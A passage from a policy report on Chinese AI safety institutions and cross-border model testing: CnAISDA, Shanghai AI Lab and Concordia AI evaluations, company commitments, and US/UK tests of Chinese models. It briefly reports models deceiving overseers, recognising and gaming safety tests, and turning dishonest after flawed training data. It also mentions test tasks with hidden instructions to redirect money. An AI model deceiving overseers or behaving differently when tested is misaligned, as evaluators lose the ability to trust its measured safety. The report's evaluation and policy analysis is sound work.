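Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition let China's institutions share the prestige, when a single new agency would have raised one above its rivals. It also let the party decide later who, if anyone, should supervise the most capable models. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing bodies, so the form alone does not prove that China was half-hearted.

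Geopolitechs, a technology-policy newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, offered a less charitable explanation: the structure may show only that China's research institutions have no common leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided on its approach, or preferred to leave things as they were. The two explanations are compatible. In both, Beijing put off deciding which Chinese body could make a developer hand over a model for testing. An agreement would force it to make that decision.

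### What it does and what it lacks

CnAISDA's main job is to give foreigners a single point of contact in China on AI safety. Before it existed, foreign institutes had to work out which of several Chinese organisations had influence. Elmgren and Guest had warned that this led them to waste effort on organisations of doubtful influence.

The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its address and phone number were Tsinghua's, and its website appeared to exist only in English, which would be strange for an organisation with duties inside China. Geopolitechs described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body that was unlikely to test models any time soon.

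Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models and studies "safety cases", structured arguments that a developer could use to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release, so it differs from CnAISDA more in capacity than in legal power. If Britain signed a treaty requiring tests before release, it would already have a team that could start on them. China would have to rely on CnAISDA's members, some of which run their own tests, and would first have to decide which of them was in charge.

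CnAISDA's best-known advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a centre for international security at Tsinghua. Her centre has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years. The CnAISDA website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues checked it, but she presented the organisation at another event in Paris and in an opinion article for the South China Morning Post. She wrote that few people saw much promise in scientific collaboration while geopolitical tensions lasted, and she urged the leading AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks.

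In the same article, Fu defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that open-sourcing ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her position also suits Chinese companies, which are among the leading developers of open models. On this issue, she may be a better guide to official thinking than Yao and Zhang, who a year later signed the London statement, which called for delaying some open-weight releases.

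### The six proposals

At the Paris event CnAISDA shared a document called the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. It makes six proposals:

1. The world should build a governance framework with the United Nations at its centre, in which AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. The international community should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or running.
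2. Countries should work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, with early warning of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.
4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share more information about safety standards, regulation and research.
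5. Governments should support international research networks, exchange technical tools, and create a group of experts to identify and assess AI risks worldwide.
6. Leading countries should help developing ones to govern AI, partly by building platforms for safety testing.

The end of the first proposal is surprisingly ambitious, because it would require someone to have the power to shut down a dangerous model. That power would be hard to arrange without binding rules if the model belonged to a company in another country. But the document doesn't give anyone this power, and it sets no dates.

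The English version of CnAISDA's third proposal is to "set early warning thresholds", while the Chinese version mentions only 预警 ("early warning"). Two rival governments could write a threshold into a treaty, such as a certain score on a test of cyberattack skills, and test for it, whereas a government could satisfy the Chinese version by publishing a bulletin.

The fifth proposal is more demanding in Chinese than in English. The English version proposes "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment", which could amount to another scientific review like Bengio's. The Chinese version calls for an expert group for risk identification and 测试评估, "testing and evaluation". If several countries' experts tested models together, that would be close to a joint test and far beyond anything CnAISDA has done since. Neither version specifies who would appoint the experts, whose models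 they would test, or whether developers would have to cooperate.

Loose translation explains the differences between the English and Chinese proposals better than an attempt to please foreigners with one text and Chinese officials with the other. An author who wanted to impress foreign testers would be unlikely to leave the word "testing" out of the English. The English text of the second proposal also mentions the manipulation of public opinion, which the Chinese text leaves out, and there is no obvious reason to hide that from Chinese officials. The organisation's name gives some support to deliberate tailoring, because the English version puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese version reverses them. Singer and colleagues think the name was a strategic choice.

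The proposals do show that CnAISDA cares about extreme risks. By contrast, France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

### How much state backing?

CnAISDA said from the start that it had government support, and Fu repeated the claim. Chinese state media covered the launch widely, but Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet endorsed the organisation in public. MLex's trade-press report *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called the association "semi-governmental".

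An official confirmed the claim in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that plans the Chinese economy. Singer and colleagues had named the NDRC as a possible sponsor the month before, so his appearance is consistent with their guess.

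There was little reason to doubt the government's support even before Huo spoke, because state universities and ministry think tanks could hardly keep telling foreigners that they represented China if the government objected. But "support" can mean permission, money or a mandate to negotiate, and only permission is well established.

Huo's background in the NDRC also matters. The bodies that have shaped China's AI rules are the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the science ministry, and one of these would probably have to enforce any duty China accepted to test models before release. The NDRC is powerful, but it focuses on growth, and its support is what one would expect if the government mainly saw CnAISDA as a way to help China's standing in a valuable industry. CAICT and CCID do at least connect CnAISDA to the industry ministry.

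### Activity since Paris

CnAISDA's first big public event after the launch was the three-hour plenary on development and safety where Huo spoke. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on safety. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That warning carries more weight from CAICT than it would from a professor. The plenary also produced a slightly revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies.

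In March 2026 CnAISDA's experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). The forum is a private body, so the meeting continued the unofficial dialogue among people who mostly knew each other already.

CnAISDA organised a more technical event during the World AI Conference in July 2026, a closed-door evening on evaluation, standards and cooperation. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes the event. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety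 benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety practices. The participants then discussed evaluation methods, whether countries could recognise each other's standards, and what AI safety institutes are for.

Mutual recognition would be useful in any treaty on testing, so it is encouraging that CnAISDA put it on the agenda. But the benchmarks and the rating scale came from CnAISDA's members, and the institute's account doesn't mention a joint test or the expert group from the Paris document. CnAISDA promises to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which leaves room for a testing role later. There is no public record of a formal agreement between CnAISDA and any foreign institute since the launch. This may be partly because the United States put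 one member, the Beijing Academy of AI, on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

Another Chinese-led organisation may also be displacing CnAISDA. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It expected the Cyberspace Administration to handle domestic rules and the new organisation to represent China and its allies abroad. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation was established on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding countries. Xi gave the keynote speech at the conference the next day.

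The prediction looks half right. The new organisation clearly has more political weight, since states belong to it and China's president spoke at the conference where it was founded. But CnAISDA held its evening on evaluation two days after the founding ceremony, and still described itself as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutes. The two organisations do different work. CnAISDA's members are well suited to comparing test methods with British specialists, which would be hard to do in a group of governments interested in spreading the benefits of AI. If Beijing had wanted only one organisation to represent China on AI abroad, the summer of 2026 would have been a natural time to close CnAISDA.

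### A victory for the worried, or a seat at the table

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a significant victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risk for years and now have an official platform. They also think the government backed it mainly to have a part in the global conversation. Both can be true, since the scientists and the government may want the organisation for different reasons. The government's reason matters more for the forecast because scientists cannot commit China to a treaty.

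As an early test, the Carnegie study also proposed watching whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier risks at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his message very similar to the previous year's. The only new commitments were the companies' voluntary ones. In October 2025 the same three researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that many observers had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to become an institute that tested frontier models. They said China had instead built something closer to an "engagement platform", which had so far taken "little substantive action" against risks on a global scale.

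Xi's speech in July 2026 is the best evidence for the more hopeful reading. As MIRI's memo quotes him, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for systems of technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His wording is close to that of the Paris document, and Singer and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. But it is difficult to credit CnAISDA itself, because China's revised national emergency plan, which lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, came out on 25 February 2025, only two weeks after the organisation's launch in Paris. Officials must have been working on the plan well before CnAISDA existed. The scientists may have influenced policy earlier, through the advisory posts they already held.

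CnAISDA's later record mostly supports the view that Beijing wanted a place in international AI discussions. Seventeen months after its launch, it was still a platform for dialogue with no announced testing role. Such a platform would be useful to a government moving towards an agreement, but also to one that only wanted to be invited to important meetings, and either could maintain it with little effort.

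Concern about frontier risks has become more visible elsewhere in the Chinese state. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had a third version of its AI safety framework. Because these bodies write rules and standards that Chinese developers have reason to follow, their work is better evidence than CnAISDA's of whether China could carry out an agreement on testing, even though foreigners see hardly any of it.

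## Safety tests of Chinese models, at home and abroad

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, as do other Chinese organisations and the American and British institutes. China now has people who could run the tests that an agreement might require, and several of their tools and methods come from abroad. But they began this work without any agreement between governments, so the work is better evidence that China could carry out an agreement than that China wants one.

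### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed member of CnAISDA, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. Developers of general-purpose models can follow its procedures to find and limit severe risks. It covers seven of them:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception, in which a model misleads the people overseeing it
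- AI research that runs out of human control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework's red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards. A model that has reached neither is in the green zone. Evaluators also consider where people will use a model and who might misuse it, so a high score on a test of ability doesn't by itself determine its zone.

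Shanghai AI Lab then applied the framework to 18 Chinese and foreign models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were green on self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow.

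For the next version, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and five were American. They tested no DeepSeek models and none of the laboratory's own. They updated the tests for five of the seven risks, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons.

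In the first part of the cyber tests, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Models quickly solved the easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering, and they rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong. These weaknesses may not have lasted, since Chinese models improved a good deal at hacking during 2026. In the second part, a model had to carry out a whole attack on its own in one of 32 simulated environments.

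Liu and colleagues found that flawed examples making up 1–5% of the training data could make a model dishonest even in unrelated subjects. A model that passes a test could therefore fail it after a little more training, so a treaty would have to say when developers must retest a model, as well as what the first test should contain.

The laboratory's methods are close to British and American ones. AI Frontiers reported that it ran evaluations with Inspect, free software that the British institute wrote for this purpose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, also saw the laboratory moving closer to British and American evaluators in the risks it studied. China had previously done little work on deception by AI models, so this shift is real progress. But anyone can download and use Inspect without permission.

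Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has its own test programme. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a framework for both evaluating and governing frontier risks. Competition between Shanghai and Beijing may be good for research, but it leaves open whose tests would count in a negotiation.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI tests models repeatedly to track changes over time. The first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI argues in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that companies' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, while one-off tests by outsiders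 cannot show a trend.

According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the May 2026 update, which covered the first quarter, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This difference is plausible because training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents is easier than training it to stay under control in situations nobody has foreseen.

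Concordia AI's August update was more alarming, reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and new tests can change an index even when the models stay the same. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, because other evaluators also found Chinese models becoming much better at cyberattacks.

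These results also depend on the models behaving normally during tests. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning about one scenario that the scenario was probably fictional. A good score on a loss-of-control test should therefore reassure inspectors less than it once did.

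Concordia AI also has interests that could bias its judgement. It has written safety frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu, and it wants Chinese developers to adopt them. But its 2026 reports were unflattering to developers, which counts in its favour.

### Company promises and what became of them

In December 2024 an industry alliance within CAICT released safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance research on frontier safety. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Zhipu and foreign developers had made in Seoul seven months earlier.

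The version released at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025 was a little more demanding. According to Concordia AI, signatories now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess more carefully how people might abuse their systems in high-risk situations. The text did not define these frontier risks. A seventh commitment, on international engagement, included exchanging good practices for assessing risks.

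It is unclear who signed the second version. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent", while Concordia AI counted five new companies joining the original 17, which suggests that nobody had left, though the website Concordia used may have listed everyone who had signed either version. DeepSeek's absence would matter because it is one of the developers whose models foreign governments most want to test. But even a full list of signatures would show only what companies had promised.

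CAICT's website also has summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found these rather generic, with little detail on what any one company does. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from them whether Tencent, for example, had tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, or what it would have done about a bad result.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the signatories promised to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, a framework explaining when a model's risks would become intolerable. Eight months after that deadline, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. This shows that a Chinese company's signature on a voluntary text is a poor guide to what the company will do, though the failing is not peculiar to Chinese companies.

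In August 2026, Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. During those two weeks, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments. Z.ai delayed the release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in software, over 1,000 of them serious.

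The two-week delay is a small version of what Yao, Zhang and other scientists had called for in London four months earlier. It was short, and Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people used the model once they had the weights. But Z.ai acted before the release, when a delay could still help defenders. It also had commercial reasons to delay, since the announcement advertised the model's abilities and presented Z.ai as an ally of network defenders.

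In November the company published a framework with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the second version of the Shanghai framework for developers who release their models' weights. It points out that many ordinary safety procedures assume the developer can still monitor how people use the model, restrict access or withdraw it, which is impossible once the weights are public. It concludes that developers of open models should set more cautious triggers before release, because nobody can rely on safeguards afterwards.

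This is closer to the Seoul promise than anything the Chinese signatories had produced by late 2025, though it offers guidance to open-weight developers in general, and the Seoul promise was for each company to have its own framework. It also leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes this risk worse. That is debatable, because they also note that a developer cannot force users of an open model to install a fix, which would presumably matter if the fault were a tendency to evade control.

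Other companies have taken smaller steps. In October 2026 AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot, a Beijing company, was curbing the help its Kimi models give with cyberattacks. Cooperation with outsiders is uneven, however. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index*. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey for the summer 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and neither did xAI or France's Mistral. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so some companies may have seen little to gain by replying.

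### What the Chinese state asks for

The government's own document has a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 and a national computer emergency centre released versions of it in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration, China's most powerful internet and AI regulator.

Version 2.0 calls for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" and for stronger checks on whether flaws in open models spread to products built on them. It also has more than 30 measures, by Geopolitechs's count, for different stages of a system's life. For instance, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and deployers should check outside tools for security holes. Its remedies for losing control of an AI system include circuit breakers and a single control for shutting the system down in an extreme situation.

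Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for stricter precautions where the risk is greater. It grades risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The five levels run from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A treaty could in principle attach different testing duties to such levels, but they are currently too general for that. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a chatbot with 50 million users posed a "considerable" or a "major" risk.

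None of this is law, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare version 2.0 to the voluntary guidance on AI risks from America's standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

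Version 3.0 continues the same series of technical guidance, so a testing provision would not bind developers until a regulator put it into a mandatory standard or a regulation. The labelling standards show that this can happen quickly, but China's binding AI rules so far have mostly covered political content, which Beijing cares about for its own reasons.

TC260 has also written a standard on responding to AI incidents, which sets four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. It does not explicitly address frontier risks, but according to AI Safety in China, its basic channels could later help with more serious ones. It could also become the domestic reporting system that China would need for its incident channel with Washington.

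CAICT is the closest thing China has to a national testing service. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish the results (ChinAI, 2026). Companies choose whether to take part, so a developer with a worrying model could decline. But the assessments give CAICT practice at testing many companies' models, which it would need if a treaty made the tests compulsory.

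In earlier tests of coding models, a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This ranking is a useful corrective to the Shanghai consensus, which two people from CAICT signed. A testing agreement based on such priorities would probably begin with cyberattacks and leave loss of control for later.

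Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese officials and developers and was not laying the groundwork for any specific international agreement. They note that Beijing released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly met the week after. If China made tests compulsory at home, a treaty requiring them would be less of a burden. But Beijing might have just as good a reason to make them compulsory if it never intended to sign any agreement.

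### American and British tests

Foreign governments test Chinese models themselves rather than wait for China to share its results. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and first examined DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also listed censorship and risks to American national security among the problems. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still trailed the leading American models.

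Two CAISI evaluations from 2026 give a better estimate of how far Chinese models trail the frontier. In April, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and by 8 July CAISI had found that its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

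GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks on computer systems, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other open Chinese models. CAISI added that anyone running an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

UK AISI looked more closely at cyberattacks, and reports testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular skills, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, to test whether a model could plan and complete a long attack by itself. Clark (2026) writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

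In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. China's only part in the test was as the developer's home country. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on real software, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20.

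Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network. The evaluators concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if instructed to and given initial access, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test favored the model because, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

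Foreign institutes can test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without consent because the weights are public. Kimi K3 is an exception. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but newspapers were already reporting the test results on 24 July. The testers may well have used Moonshot's online service, as any customer could. This access is less secure than having the weights, because Moonshot can cut off a customer, but it still doesn't require a decision by the Chinese government.

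Chinese testers can also evaluate American models, as Liu and colleagues did with closed-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. By early 2026, Chinese and American laboratories were testing each other's released models without a treaty that gave them the right to do so.

### Why shared methods are weak evidence of a coming agreement

Shared testing methods would help if the two governments decided to negotiate. Suppose a proposed treaty made developers delay any model that scored above 50% on an agreed test of cyberattack skills. If Chinese and American testers already used the same software and similar tasks, they could repeat each other's work and find out why their scores differed, and negotiators could spend less time on definitions.

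Test results for Chinese models still leave room for dispute. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it nearer the older GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI also reported a widening gap between China and the US, although an independent index showed a fairly steady one. Z.ai's own tests put GLM-5.3 behind only two American models on ExploitBench. A few weeks earlier, the two governments' institutes had found GLM-5.2 far behind the American leaders. The change may reflect a real improvement, but a developer's own score isn't enough to prove it.

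Safety practices can spread between countries without a binding agreement. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software because it was good and free, and Chinese companies copied the Seoul commitments without their government taking on any obligation. AI Frontiers calls this an "organic diffusion of best practices", which can make different countries' safety work more alike even while a global framework remains out of reach. Chinese and British testers would very likely use the same tools even if no treaty were coming, so this overlap should barely change how likely a treaty seems.

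Shared methods may even reduce the demand for a treaty. The US government learned a good deal about Kimi K3 within eight days of its release, without offering China anything in return. If Chinese developers also voluntarily delay their most dangerous models, some American officials will question why they should accept limits on American companies to get the same result.

One argument for a treaty is that tests after release come too late for an open model and reveal nothing about models that a company uses only internally. A treaty could cover both cases. The need would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, and some of the strongest models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-max, are already closed. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* judged that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open weights, so foreign testers will probably still have open Chinese models to test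 for a while.

Test results can also make rivals more suspicious of each other. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese models dated 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It warns that these models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations fail to detect, and one annex covers Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. The company's two-week delay and safety framework evidently did not earn it trust in Congress. American politicians can use a worrying test result to argue for keeping Chinese models out just as easily as negotiators can use it to argue for common rules.

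These effects can cancel out. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that both governments come to want a binding agreement in 8% of possible futures, and that when they do, they have a 50% chance of finding checks they both trust. The chance of an agreement is then 0.08 × 0.50, or 4%. If shared methods raise the 50% to 60%, the chance of an agreement rises to 4.8%. But if the same methods also make a treaty seem less urgent, so that both governments want one in only 7% of futures, the chance is 4.2%. If they want one in only 6.7%, it is back to about 4%.

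## China's absence from the international testing network

The American and British institutes that test Chinese models also compare methods with other institutes through a network of nine countries and the European Union. China is not a member. Its absence could mean that Beijing doesn't want foreigners to have access to its models, or equally that the members don't want China to have access to their tests.

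### From Seoul to Seoul

At the Bletchley summit, China agreed to support an "inclusive" network of research on frontier safety. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union announced a narrower plan for a network of institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) describes their "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories hoped to share information about models, create evaluations together and promote "appropriate research security practices", but they did not say what made a country a key partner. Chinese representatives attended the summit but did not sign the statement, and it is unclear whether anyone asked them to.

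The network first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the European Union. Kenya was a member although it had not signed, so the lack of a signature did not rule out membership for China.

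In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and inclusion. On inclusion, members promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", but they did not explain how a country could join. Just before the network met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) pointed out that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible. It also had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. China therefore had no formal way to apply, and its chances of joining depended largely on the British and American governments.

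In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes' names already had. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the changes to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

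Two months later, the United States gave its own reasons for belonging to the network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The statement does not name China, but "authoritarian influence" almost certainly includes China's.

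The network returned to Seoul in July 2026, during a large machine-learning conference. Companies and civil society organisations joined the discussions. AISI's account of the meeting has the most recent list of members, the same ten as in San Francisco.

### What the members do together

Most of the work is about how to run a good test. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had agreed by early 2026 that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and say how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should consider whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They had not settled how much to publish when the methods could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a complete product rather than the model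 inside it.

These are sensible rules that a Chinese laboratory could follow tomorrow without joining anything. The members' joint tests require more of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of which countries have real control over such tests, counts three published exercises:

- a pilot in November 2024 by the American, British and Singaporean institutes
- an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025
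- an exercise on AI agents in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part

The study found no later exercise by the whole network, but some members have continued testing in smaller groups. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee settle in, and checked whether the agents leaked private information.

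The language test covered Mandarin and Cantonese even though China did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how two open models, from France's Mistral and from Google, handled harmful requests in ten languages. Australia led the Mandarin testing and Canada led the Cantonese. The Canadians translated the requests for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some requests no longer made sense, such as one about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada. Testers from China would presumably have avoided some such mistakes, and they would have had more colleagues to check each other's work.

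### A joint test of AI agents

The July 2025 exercise best shows what membership involves. It tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two halves, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on cyberattacks.

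The Singaporean half went as follows:

1. The institutes collected tasks, mostly from public test sets. Some were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
2. They built imitation tools, so that an agent could appear to send an email or move money without doing so.
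3. They translated everything from English into eight languages, including Mandarin, Hindi and Kiswahili. There were 156 tasks and 132 tools in each language.
4. Singapore ran two models as agents, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. The report does not name them.
5. People at each institute marked the results in their own languages as a pass or a fail. Two further models marked them as well, to show whether a machine could replace the human markers.

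Some institutes then changed one part of the set-up. South Korea altered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also tested models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally did better. France ran the test on another model and rewrote the instructions for the automated graders.

The agents did badly, with the larger model passing 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. But an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use the tools, so the low scores partly reflect incompetence. Each result came from a single run, and Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

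The two machine markers were not good enough to replace people. One disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If Chinese and American inspectors relied on automatic marking, they could reach different verdicts on the same behaviour because they had tested it in different languages.

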